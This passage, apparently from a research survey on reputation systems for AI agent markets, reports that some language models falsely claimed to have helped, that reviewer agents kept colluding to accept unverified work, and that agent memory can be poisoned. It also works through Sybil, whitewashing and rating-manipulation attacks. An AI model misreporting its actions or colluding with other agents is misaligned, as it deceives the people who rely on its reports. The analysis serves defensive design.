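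ALIGN suggests that a shared understanding of records also matters. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the verbal gossip with a 0 or 1 and didn't say what the numbers meant, most models cooperated much less. Explaining that 1 was positive helped, but several models still did worse than with verbal gossip. This fits Tewolde's explanation that agents in *CoopEval* had histories but no agreed way to read them. A review such as "B refused to work with a known cheat" also explains why B defected, which a bare record of defections does not.

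Differences between the agents may also have contributed. *CoopEval* mixed six models, some of which defected at the start, while the main RepuNet experiments used a single model and a partly altruistic group. No study has changed these features one at a time. Adding verbal gossip or a choice of partners to *CoopEval* would be an informative next experiment.

### Cooperative agents can still lie about others

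None of these studies gave agents a strong reason to lie about somebody else:

| Study | Could agents spread false reports? | Could they gain by it? | What did the researchers measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoopEval* | No, the system supplied accurate histories | No | Cooperation |
| RepuNet | Yes | Not directly | Whether gossip was positive or negative |
| ALIGN | Yes | Not by lying about others, but possibly by lying about themselves | The tone of gossip and the honesty of self-reports |
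| COOPER | No, the method assumes truthful gossip | No | Cooperation |

In RepuNet's energy scenario, about 90% of gossip was positive. This could be because most agents behaved well or because the model tends to praise, and the sentiment scores can't distinguish the two. In ALIGN, some agents praised defectors or criticised agents that had helped, but cooperation continued. It might break down if agents lied for their own gain, because a liar would choose the reports that benefited it most, and a group of liars could support one another's stories.

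On the code platform, B might always deliver working programs but reject good work by its rivals. A reputation based on how B treats its partners would remain excellent. RepuNet would make B's lies more effective, because listeners judge gossip partly by the reputation of the agent that spreads it. The same problem arises when a platform uses a performance record in place of a reporting record.

Of these studies, an extension of ALIGN comes closest to testing honest reporting, because donors reported their own actions and could lie. Most of the ordinary chat models told the truth in more than 88% of rounds. DeepSeek with reasoning reported truthfully in 100% of rounds, but it also helped in 100%, so it had no refusals to conceal. The o4-mini model helped in 94% of rounds and reported truthfully in 97%. If its false reports all concealed a refusal to help, it lied about roughly half of its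 refusals.

In a game where a donor could help a recipient, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B sometimes refused to help but claimed they had, which reduced their own payoffs. But the recipient knew what had happened and could publicly contradict the donor. If an agent sees a file become corrupted and says nothing, there may be no such witness.

A more relevant experiment would have agents compete for a limited number of places and report on their rivals, with the truth known only to the experimenter. Some groups would see how accurate each agent's past reports were, and others would not. If reputation encourages honest reports, agents should underrate their rivals less often in the groups that see these records.

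### Agents whose parts can change

All these experiments keep each agent's identity fixed, but identities may not stay fixed in an open market. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation is therefore the wrong tool for governing language-model agents. This Hu is a different person from the lead author of the blockchain scheme described earlier.

Their argument starts from how reputation works among people. Others observe someone's behaviour, reward or punish it, and keep a record that affects future opportunities. For this to encourage good behaviour, they say, eight conditions must hold:

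- The individual keeps the same identity.
- Its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour.
- It interacts repeatedly.
- Both it and the community remember what happened.
- Others can observe its behaviour or receive reliable reports.
- A bad reputation hurts it.
- A new identity is expensive.
- Others learn from seeing it punished.

A language-model agent combines a model, a prompt, a set of tools and a memory, and its owner can replace any of them while keeping the agent's name. Changing a few words in the prompt can change the agent's character. The model doesn't learn from a punishment while in use, and the owner can erase the agent's memory of it. The owner can also copy the agent. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek conclude that a reputation score stays with the name, though the parts that determine the agent's behaviour may have changed. They point out that RepuNet avoids this problem by using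 stable agents with lasting identities. ALIGN and *CoopEval* avoid it in the same way.

An old score can be misleading after an agent changes. Suppose B has forty good reports and its owner switches to a cheaper model that is right only 60% of the time. By a rough calculation, B's score under the Beta rule takes about 64 more reports to fall below 0.75. With a decay factor of 0.9, the score of an agent with a long record falls below 0.75 after about seven. Decay therefore shortens the period in which the score is misleading, but clients who rely on the first few reports after the change still get no warning.

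The claim that agents can't respond to punishment is less convincing. An agent can avoid a future punishment without suffering or learning from an earlier one, as long as it understands the consequences and follows its instructions to maximise its payoff. DeepSeek and o4-mini did this in ALIGN, at least while they could see the public record and the rules. Whether an agent will do the same in a real market depends on the goals its owner gives it.

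Hu, Rong and Van Kleek would replace reputation with rules and monitoring that restrict in advance what agents can do. This can only partly solve the problem of dishonest reporting, because monitoring couldn't easily reveal that a reviewer agent noticed a fault in the code and left it out of its review.

### Holding the owner responsible

Even if an agent ignores reputation, reputation could still give the person or company behind the agent an incentive to make its reviews honest. An owner keeps its identity when it replaces a model, has money to lose, and can choose a model and prompt that produce honest reviews.

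Judging an owner's agents together may also strengthen the incentive to report honestly. In the earlier example without a stake, a 50% chance of losing 9 credits in future benefits was too little to deter an agent from a lie that earned it 5. Suppose an owner runs ten such agents, and a proven lie by one ends the good standing of all of them. The expected loss from a single lie then rises from 4.5 credits to 45. If all ten lie at once, the owner gains 50 credits but is almost certain to be caught and lose 90, provided that the platform checks each report independently.

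Mistaken punishments also do more harm. If the platform wrongly punishes 5% of honest reports, an honest owner of ten agents has a 40% chance of losing everything in any one round. The platform should therefore punish a whole group only when it has strong proof of a lie, and count ordinary errors only against the agent that made them.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek accept that holding owners responsible works for services with an identifiable operator, but they say it fails in two situations. When chains of delegation are long, the human who takes the blame may have had little control over what happened. Some agents, such as those created by other agents or those that pay for their own computing, may have no responsible human at all.

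A platform can partly avoid the second problem by admitting only agents with a registered owner or a sufficient stake, though this makes the market less open. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek acknowledge that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical. They regard this as economic regulation, not reputation, but the distinction matters little to a platform that just wants honest reviews.

The first problem is harder to avoid. B's owner may rent a model from a company that updates it without notice, or an attacker may tamper with B's memory. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. Punishing the owner gives it a reason to test updates and secure the agent, but punishing it for something it couldn't have noticed would not make its reports more honest.

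Owner responsibility also leaves clients with the question of whether the agent they are hiring is the one that earned the record. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, propose an identifier that depends on both the owner and the agent's parts:

identifier = H(program, H(configuration), owner, random number),

where H is a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The program enters the formula in a form that keeps its code private. The configuration can include the model's weights, the prompt, the permitted tools and the safety rules. Each update adds a signed entry to a chain of versions, so clients can see that B has changed without seeing its code.

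In tests, generating a proof that an agent was running its registered configuration took about 39 to 52 seconds for small amounts of data and up to 190 seconds for 16 kilobytes. Checking the proof took about 70 milliseconds. Proving every step of an agent's reasoning would be far too slow, so Zhang, Ma and colleagues reserve the most demanding proofs for disputes.

The proof identifies the agent's configuration but doesn't show that the configuration is honest. The listed parts also don't include the agent's memory, which an owner might still edit to change the agent's behaviour. An owner that rents a model can't fingerprint weights it never sees, so the model's supplier would have to cooperate.

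The platform must also decide what happens to B's record after an update. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek favour re-evaluating the agent and resetting its record after any change to it. But owners would avoid useful updates if fixing a typo in the prompt erased forty good reports. A better rule might keep the owner's record of proven lies, give less weight to the agent's old accuracy record, and have the new version review some changes whose quality is already known.

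There is little direct evidence on how owners of AI agents would respond to reputation. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek cite research showing that eBay sellers with strong histories can charge more, so reputation rewards the people behind an account. They also cite a finding that about 95% of listings on a large rental platform had near-top ratings, so the ratings did little to help clients choose.

The selection experiment in *CoopEval* roughly models owners switching to whichever language model earns the most. A version of it for reputation would be especially useful because it could show whether owners who care only about earnings would end up with agents that protect their records, or with agents that exploit those that do.

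## Fake identities and manufactured ratings

An owner can whitewash an agent by dropping an identity with a bad record and running the same agent under a new one. In a Sybil attack, the owner uses many identities at once to raise its own agent's ratings or lower those of others. Suppose B has two good ratings and eight bad ones, which gives it a score of 0.25 under the Beta rule. A new identity brings the score back to 0.5, and ten good ratings from fake clients then raise it to 0.92.

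Both attacks change who gets counted, but most of the rewards described so far assume that the platform knows who is being counted. Peer prediction, for example, compares B's verdict with C's. If one owner runs both, they can use the same shortcut and earn more than they would from honest work. Extra identities can also increase an agent's share of the credit for joint work.

### Copying a whole network

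In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (2005), Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is safe from Sybil attacks. The computer scientist Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves the reputations unchanged. The score then depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the agents are.

The proof works by copying the entire market. Suppose there are 100 agents, of which C has the highest score and B is in 60th place. B opens 100 accounts, one for each real agent, and has them rate one another exactly as the real agents did. There are now two identical networks with no ratings between them. If every real agent swapped names with its copy, the pattern of ratings would stay the same, so each copy must have the same score as its original. B therefore controls an account, the copy of C, that is tied for first place.

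This works against every symmetric function that ranks any agent above another. A function that gives everyone the same score is safe, but useless.

Jøsang and Ismail's rule can't prevent the attack without also shutting out the first honest agents. It ignores favourable reports from agents without a record, so neither a group of new fakes nor the first honest agents could build up records. Any feature of the rule that let the honest agents do so would also work for copies of them.

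EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, shows both the problem and a partial solution. Each agent i counts its satisfactory dealings with agent j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It sets negative results to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1, which gives its trust in j, cᵢⱼ. An agent's overall score is the trust it gets from others, weighted by their own scores:

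tⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ.

The program gives every agent the same starting score, then applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. If B has copied the network, the copies start with half of the total trust and keep it, so every copy ends up with the same score as its original.

The solution is to give up symmetry by choosing some agents to trust in advance. In this version, a fraction a of all trust returns to these agents at each step:

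tⱼ = (1 − a) Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ + a pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share that goes to agent j, which is zero for agents that nobody chose. No trust flows into the copied network, so its scores fall to zero. But B can still profit from a fake identity if some real agents trust B. Suppose a is 15%. If B gives all its trust to a fake that gives all of it back, the trust passes back and forth and B counts it many times. B's score becomes 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6 times what it gets from others.

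Some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof too, a result that Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) credit to Cheng and Friedman in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. The paper proposes stronger requirements for systems in which agents do work for one another. One reason for them is that agents in such systems use up their reputation when they receive work. Suppose B has earned enough trust to receive 10 credits' worth of free work, and it vouches for 100 fakes. Even if no fake scores higher than B, each could collect 10 credits' worth, and B would get 1,000 credits' worth in total.

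### What a fresh start costs everyone

Whitewashing is harmless to the platform if a new name is worth less than even an old one with a bad record. The simplest way to ensure this is to treat all newcomers badly, which Friedman and Resnick (2001) call making newcomers "pay their dues" in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. Agents with good records refuse to cooperate fully with new ones for a while, so an agent that misbehaves and changes its name has to go through that period again.

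In the earlier example without a stake, a lie earned B 5 credits and losing its good standing for ever cost it 9. Suppose now that the platform catches every lie. If newcomers get good standing at once, B can lie, change its name and lose nothing. If they must wait T rounds, a change of name costs B

9(1 − 0.9ᵀ)

credits, where 0.9 is B's discount factor. This exceeds 5 when T is at least 8. If the platform catches only half of all lies, no waiting period is long enough, because even permanent exclusion did not deter B in that case.

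The wait also costs every honest newcomer about 5.1 credits, on top of the disadvantage of having no record. If 2% of agents leave in each round and new ones replace them, about 15% of agents are waiting at any time, although all of them may be honest. Everyone else loses the work these agents could have done.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than this one. As long as agents can discard their records for free, a platform can't avoid the loss of cooperation by using a better rule for judging records. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of slides on the same problem, says that the option of anonymity makes reputation "a strategic variable, controlled by each player".

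*Cheap Pseudonyms* lists alternatives that make names scarce, such as charging for identifiers or using identifier commitments, which bind each participant to a single name. In the example, charging 5.1 credits for a name would deter B just as the wait does, and the platform could spend the money on checking reports, whereas waiting produces nothing. But a fee high enough to deter lies on the most tempting jobs would keep out many honest agents. A commitment to one name avoids this problem, but somebody has to verify that each owner has only one, which is difficult when owners can run any number of agents.

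*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes similar rules for a market in which agents are ranked using reports from the agents that hire them. New identifiers start with little influence and must build it over several reporting periods, unless the agent posts a stake or provides stronger proof of identity. The design also gives newcomers a visible starting rank to encourage them to join. A higher starting rank reduces what a penalised agent loses by coming back as a newcomer.

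### Ratings in a public registry

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. It went live on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner and authorised operators can rate it by paying a transaction fee. But an owner can still rate the agent by opening another account.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, about 155,000 in all:

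| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings that cite no payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers linked by funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

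Many of the 173,473 agents registered on the three chains may not be functioning agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% of those on BNB Smart Chain and 15% of those on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service.

A reviewer can attach evidence of a payment or a task, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, the funding links described below flagged 92.6% of the ratings with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues also found that only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever made a payment of the kind used in x402, a standard that lets software pay for web services. The rest may have used free services or paid in another way, so they didn't necessarily invent their experience, but nobody can confirm it.

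### Why one rating is enough

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any target τ. The registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, so an attacker can always submit the rating it needs. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

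The numbers also have no fixed meaning. Some reviewers give marks out of 5 and others out of 100, and 730 ratings on Base recorded an agent's revenue. Averaging all of an agent's ratings could therefore combine marks for quality with sums of money.

Limiting ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 would stop the single extreme rating, but an attacker could still add several perfect ones. To raise the average from m to τ, it needs

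n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with three ratings averaging 87 needs one to reach 90, and an agent with 40 such ratings needs 12. Most agents in the registry have very few ratings. On tags that appear to use a scale up to 100, the median agent on each chain needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and 68% to 88% of agents needed five or fewer. On Base, the median cost of moving an agent past 90 was therefore $0.0027.

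Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed average, which ignores extreme ratings. Both help against a single crafted rating but much less against ratings from many accounts. To drag down the median of the agent with 1,552 ratings, an attacker would need slightly more than 1,552 low ones, which would cost about $4.20 at Base prices. A better formula makes an attack more expensive, but it doesn't identify which reviewers' ratings should count.

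The standard's designers warn in its specification that an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, and the summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers to include. Separate systems that rate reviewers were supposed to help callers choose them, but Xiong and colleagues found that these systems had yet to emerge.

The possible gains were also small. The median agent on Base, among those with payments the researchers could attribute to them, had received $0.70. That is 259 times the cost of the attack but still little incentive for fraud. The study doesn't show that manipulated ratings caused any buyer to lose money.

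### How much shared funding proves

The estimate that most reviewers were linked is based only on how their accounts were first funded. Every account needs some of its blockchain's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it the first amount. Xiong and colleagues identified the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source, even if the reviewers were on different chains.

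A shared source of funds doesn't prove that the same party controls the accounts. Exchanges often pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one account. The study excludes funding by smart contracts but describes no filter for exchange accounts, so strangers who use the same exchange may appear linked. A service that opens accounts for its users could also make them appear linked. Tracing the money back through several accounts makes these false links more likely. The method can also miss a careful attacker, who would fund each account from a different source.

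The behaviour of some linked groups is better evidence. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 made no transactions afterwards. Independent customers would be very unlikely to behave this way. The main measure leaves out funding by contracts, so it may have missed this group. On Ethereum, nine accounts with the same funder submitted 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

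On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three quarters of all ratings on the chain. They wrote 6,295 of these within 24 hours, and 73% of their ratings were exactly 70. This looks automated, but 70 is an odd score for promoting an agent. For agents on this chain that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the average by a median of 9.1 points. On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised the average by a median of 11.0 points, and by 15.9 for agents that offered a service. The Ethereum pattern fits an attempt to attract buyers much better than the BNB Smart Chain pattern does.

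One party may also have an innocent reason to submit many ratings. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports that a single address wrote 645 of the 980 ratings given to the first 10,000 agents. Common labels on these early ratings included "liveness" and "reachability", which an automatic monitor could check honestly for hundreds of agents. Liu flags addresses that write many ratings or rate their own agents, but treats the flags as a screening tool rather than a finding of malice.

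The percentages are therefore best read as the share of reviewers that a buyer shouldn't assume are independent. Even so, the registry contains little usable evidence, because removing the flagged reviewers leaves only about 12,000 of the 155,000 ratings, and most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base are left with no ratings.

Xiong and colleagues also recommend requiring each rating to refer to a real payment. This alone would not stop an owner from paying their own agent from another account. The money would return to the owner, and the rating would meet the requirement because the payment was real.

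### Scores that start from the buyer's own suppliers

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes using payments to make this kind of self-dealing ineffective. The system ignores ratings and scores providers separately for each buyer. It starts with the providers that the buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and then finds new providers that those customers have paid.

Suppose a client has paid a reviewer, R, $4 and now needs a tester. A second client has paid $8 to R and $8 to a tester, T, and a third has paid $1 to each. Two routes connect the first client to T, each going through R and then one of the other clients. Anduin treats each payment total as the capacity of a pipe and calculates how much could flow from the first client to T. Both routes share the pipe from the first client to R, which carries only 4, so T's score is 4.

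Suppose an attacker owns a fake tester, F, and 1,000 fake clients. The fake clients can pay F any amount, because the attacker keeps the money and loses only the fees. But no route reaches F unless the fake clients also pay R, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. If they pay R $3 in total, F can't score more than 3, however many fake clients share the payments.

The proof uses the max-flow min-cut theorem. A cut is any set of pipes whose removal separates the start from the end, and the flow can't exceed a cut's total capacity. Every route to F passes from one of the buyer's suppliers to a fake client. These connections form a cut, and their total capacity is the amount m that the fakes have paid to those suppliers. Therefore

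score of F ≤ m.

The buyer's own payments form another cut, so under this basic version no provider can score more than the buyer has spent. Many candidates therefore tie. Ramji and colleagues found ties for 78% of the buyers in their test, so they also tried two versions that spread the scores further. In the summed version, each of the other clients can use the buyer's full $4 separately, so T scores 4 + 1 = 5. In the amplified version, the capacity of the buyer's pipe is multiplied by the number of other clients that connect R to T, here two, and those clients share it, so T scores 8. The bound of m holds for all three versions, so under the amplified one the attacker would have to spend more than $8 at R to overtake T.

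### The price of first place

Ramji and colleagues tested the scores on x402 payments. They used 90 days of records up to June 21, 2026, and selected 813 buyers that in the next 30 days paid an established provider they had never paid before. Each buyer had about 381 candidates on average. The researchers measured how often each rule put the buyer's actual next provider first, and calculated the lowest cost at which an attacker could put a fake provider first for all 813 buyers:

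| Rule | Correct first choice | Cost of first place |
|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of buyers who share a supplier (similarity) | 23.2% | $358 |
| Total spending by those buyers | 12.1% | $0.02 |
| Basic flow | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The similarity rule is a standard method in recommendation systems. An attacker can exploit it by opening accounts that each make a tiny payment to one of the buyer's suppliers and another to the fake provider. Amplified flow predicts almost as well as the similarity rule and costs 23 times as much to attack. Counting buyers looks much safer only because taking first place meant matching the leading provider's enormous number of payments, whereas reaching the top ten cost $848.

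The cost of $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total, or about $10 per buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and capturing it alone cost $291, compared with $1.86 under the similarity rule. The scheme makes attacks expensive relative to small payments, but an attacker that could divert even 3% of the largest buyer's spending to itself would still profit.

The calculation counts money paid to honest suppliers as lost, but the attacker gets their services in return. If the attacker can use or resell those services, its true cost is lower than m.

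Another weakness is that the bound covers only one fake provider at a time. Once the fake clients have paid R, they can pay ten fake testers instead of one for a few more fees, and all ten get the same score. An attacker could therefore fill the top ten for little more than the price of first place, though Ramji and colleagues tested only a single fake provider.

The proof assumes that anyone can open accounts, and that the attacker controls none of the suppliers the buyer already uses. If R were dishonest, it could return the fake clients' money, and they could give F any score while paying only the fees. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the fake provider. An attacker that does some honest business first gets a higher score, but it has earned the increase.

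A buyer without any payments has no starting point, and a new provider has no score until another customer of the buyer's suppliers pays it. Anduin thus imposes its own version of dues on newcomers. These dues became more explicit when the researchers weighted payments by the number of different days on which a customer paid a provider, and correct first choices rose to 25.5%. An attacker would then have to wait as well as pay, but the researchers could not express the waiting time in dollars.

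### Custom and honest reporting

Anduin scores providers by the business they attract, and a busy provider isn't necessarily honest or accurate. In just over half of the buyer-provider pairs in the data, the buyer had paid the provider only once. Some of those buyers may have been satisfied and needed nothing more, while others may have felt cheated and left, but their payments raise the provider's score equally. The test has the same limitation, because it checks whether a rule predicts where buyers go next, not whether they were satisfied.

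If authors on the code platform choose and pay their own reviewers, a reviewer that approves everything may attract more customers than one that finds faults. A score based on payments would then rank the less honest reviewer higher. The method would work better if the people harmed when faulty code passes review paid for the reviews.

Ramji and colleagues justify using payments partly because ratings are scarce, citing Xiong and colleagues for a total of under 4,000. But Xiong and colleagues counted about 155,000 ratings, and the lower figure would fit Ethereum alone. The argument still has some force because few ratings came from reviewers without suspicious links.

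### Limiting what fakes can take

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the same theorem to decide whether a payment may go through, whereas Anduin helps a buyer choose a provider. AgentValve also keeps ratings, which affect how much agents can spend later.

In AgentValve, agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. A payment requires one or more paths between the buyer and the provider with enough unused trust. Suppose honest agents A and C each extend 10 units of trust to accounts that B controls. B opens more accounts and has them extend 1,000 units to each other. Every path from an honest agent to B's accounts still has to use one of the two original connections, so honest agents can have at most 20 units at risk at any time.

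The limit applies to all of B's accounts together because each payment reserves the trust it uses. If A pays 10 units to one fake, nobody can use that connection to pay another fake until the first payment is settled. AgentValve therefore prevents a group of fakes from taking far more than the limit while each stays within it, a problem suggested by Stannat and colleagues' stronger requirements.

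Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities. The amount at risk stayed the same, but rules that set spending limits by the number or total value of positive ratings allowed 10,000 times as much as with one identity. The result follows directly from the design, so it mainly confirms that the program works as intended.

Like EigenTrust with chosen agents, AgentValve needs someone to trust at the start, so it assumes a set of honest "TrustRoots". A new provider can pay one of them a non-refundable fee and receive the same amount of trust in return, up to a fixed budget. An attacker that pays 10 units puts only 10 more units of other agents' money at risk. The fee is like the entry fees that make whitewashing expensive, but it grows with the amount of trust a newcomer wants.

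The protection also blocks honest payments. In a network built from Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 agents and few connections, 50% of sampled payments went through under the most generous limits tested. For another 44%, the network didn't contain enough trust to carry the payment by any route. On denser artificial networks, almost all payments succeeded. Admitting a common payment on Ethereum costs between $0.04 and $0.21, far more than the median x402 payment of $0.01 in Ramji and colleagues' data. AgentValve therefore makes more sense for larger purchases or on cheaper blockchains.

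### Ratings that cost trust

After a purchase through AgentValve, the buyer can give one of three ratings. Suppose E pays C 5 units through B, using E's trust in B and B's trust in C:

- A positive rating releases the reserved trust and adds 5 units of direct trust from E to C.
- A neutral rating releases the reserved trust and changes nothing else.
- A negative rating permanently removes 5 units from both connections on the path.

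A buyer can destroy trust between honest agents by routing purchases through them and then complaining falsely. AgentValve limits this damage by requiring the attacker to have paid honest providers before, and by limiting the length of paths. If a path can have at most six connections, attackers can destroy at most five units of trust between honest agents for each unit they have paid to honest agents. The calculation counts gross payments, so an attacker that gets refunds may spend much less.

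The same rule discourages true complaints. If C delivers nothing and E reports it, E loses 5 units of its trust in B, which it might have needed to reach other providers. E would keep those units by giving a neutral rating. A buyer that cares only about its own future purchases may therefore stay neutral, and C could use the same trust to cheat another buyer. Not rating C has the same effect, because the system treats a missing rating as neutral after a deadline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a provider can repeat a fraud if buyers don't recognise it in time, so the limit of 20 units applies at any one moment, not to total losses over time.

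To protect reports, a platform could limit votes instead of payments. Zhang and colleagues mention SumUp, an older system that uses flow through a trust network to limit the influence of votes. On the code platform, a client could count ratings only up to the amount of trust that flows from it to the agents that gave them. If honest agents extended a total of 20 units of trust to B's accounts and each rating used one unit, at most 20 of those accounts' ratings would count, whether B had 20 accounts or 10,000. B could still use all 20 to lie, so the platform would also need to give agents a reason to withdraw trust from accounts whose ratings prove false.

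## Collusion among evaluators

Agents with different owners can collude, so confirming who they are doesn't prevent collusion. Suppose A submits a faulty change and B sees the fault, but B and C have agreed to approve the change.

If the platform pays 1 credit for matching verdicts, the agreement earns each reviewer 1 credit for certain. B would expect only 0.64 credits from an honest rejection if C were honest too. The scheme of Miller and colleagues, which pays B for predicting C's report, has the same weakness. Suppose a point is worth 11 credits, roughly the value at which testing becomes worthwhile. The table shows how much more B expects to earn by approving than it would if both reviewers were honest:

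| | No side payment | A pays 5 credits for an approval |
|---|---|---|
| Only B approves falsely | −6.4 | −1.4 |
| B and C have agreed to approve | 5.2 | 10.2 |

A would have to pay B more than 6.4 credits to approve if C does not. If B and C agree to approve, they gain even without a bribe. B also has a reason to keep the agreement, because rejecting while C approves would lose B 9.4 credits and any payment from A. If the platform doubles the value of a point, the bribe needed for one reviewer doubles, but so does the gain from lying together.

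Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, which deducts credit when reviewers' verdicts match on unrelated changes, fails even without collusion if reviewers use the same shortcut, such as the reputation of a change's author. Collusion makes the scheme easier to defeat, because B and C can agree on any pattern, such as approving even-numbered changes and rejecting odd-numbered ones. If the platform noticed the pattern, they could agree on another.

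### Agreements between language-model agents

Language-model agents can collude in this way without being told to. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a test designed by Shi and colleagues, who had found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Two agents each check a Python function for bugs, then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after reading its partner's complete log, but the logs have at least 2,000 characters and messages are limited to 200, so the rule always requires a rejection. The agents earn 10 points when a verdict matches the actual quality of the work, and accepting usually earns more points than rejecting. An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept.

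Cahyono let 15 pairs on each of three models develop this habit, then changed the conditions. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
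| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent usually stopped collusion only briefly. While the reward remained in place, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs, even though the replacement used a different model.

Collusion is a strong word for this behaviour, because the agents mostly accepted good work without the required evidence. When Cahyono let complete logs through and planted faulty work, the agents with a history of collusion accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces, so the experiment doesn't show that they would knowingly approve bad code. The results do show that agents can keep accepting unverified work after the reward for doing so is gone, and that making proper checks possible can stop this.

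### Payments that resist collusion

In *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (2007), Jurca and Faltings looked for payments that would keep reports honest in four collusion scenarios. Their *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2009) extends those results.

| Who colludes | Can they share their gains? | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, using the same strategy | No | Honesty can be the only equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy |
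| Everyone, using different strategies | No | Dishonest equilibria always remain, but at least one colluder can be worse off than under honesty |
| Some agents, using different strategies | No | Honesty can be each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do, but not if more than half of all agents collude |
| Some agents, using different strategies | Yes | Honesty can earn the group the most, even if only one agent is outside it |

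The last two results assume that everyone outside the group is honest. If all agents collude and share their gains, no payments work, because the group will choose whichever reports earn the most in total.

Their main idea is to compare each report with several others and pay most when all but one of those others agree with it. In their example, a plumber is good with probability 0.8, and a good plumber satisfies 90% of customers while a bad one satisfies 15%. If the platform compares each report with only one other, it can pay $2.62 for matching complaints and $1.54 for matching praise. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium with an average payment of $1.41, but if all customers complain, each earns $2.62.

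With four customers, Jurca and Faltings use these payments instead, where ε is a very small amount:

| Positive reports among the other three | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for a complaint | 0 | $12.37 | 0 | ε |
| Payment for praise | ε | 0 | $6.29 | 0 |

After good work, a customer believes there is a 0.236 probability that exactly two of the other three are satisfied, and a 0.039 probability that exactly one is. The customer therefore earns $1.48 on average for praise and $0.48 for a complaint. After bad work, the customer earns $2.84 on average for a complaint and $0.73 for praise. If everyone gives praise regardless of the work's quality, nobody earns anything, and any customer can gain ε by complaining.

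The method needs at least four reports because it must reward praise and complaints for different mixtures of the other reports. With only three reports, each has two others to be compared with, and the only possible mixture is one praising and one complaining.

Stronger protection usually costs more. The formulas and payment tables in the 2009 paper imply these average costs per honest report in the plumber example, if honesty must beat lying by at least $1:

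| Protection against | Reports compared | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Individual lies only | 4 | $1.15 |
| Two colluders that can't share gains | 4 | $1.25 |
| Any shared dishonest strategy that pays more than honesty | 4 | $1.30 |
| Any dishonest equilibrium with a shared strategy | 4 | $1.82 |
| Three colluders that share gains | 6 | $4.95 |
| Five colluders that share gains | 6 | About $1,785 |

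In simulations of 5,000 random cases, protecting against colluders that couldn't share gains added almost nothing to the cost until the colluders made up a third of the agents. Beyond that, the cost rose exponentially.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The $1.82 scheme prevents collusion only if everyone uses the same strategy. Suppose three customers always give praise and the fourth always complains. The first three earn $6.29 each. The fourth earns only ε, but would earn nothing by giving praise, so nobody gains by switching. The four earn about $18.87 in total, compared with $7.29 if they all reported honestly. If they share the money or take turns complaining, each averages $4.72.

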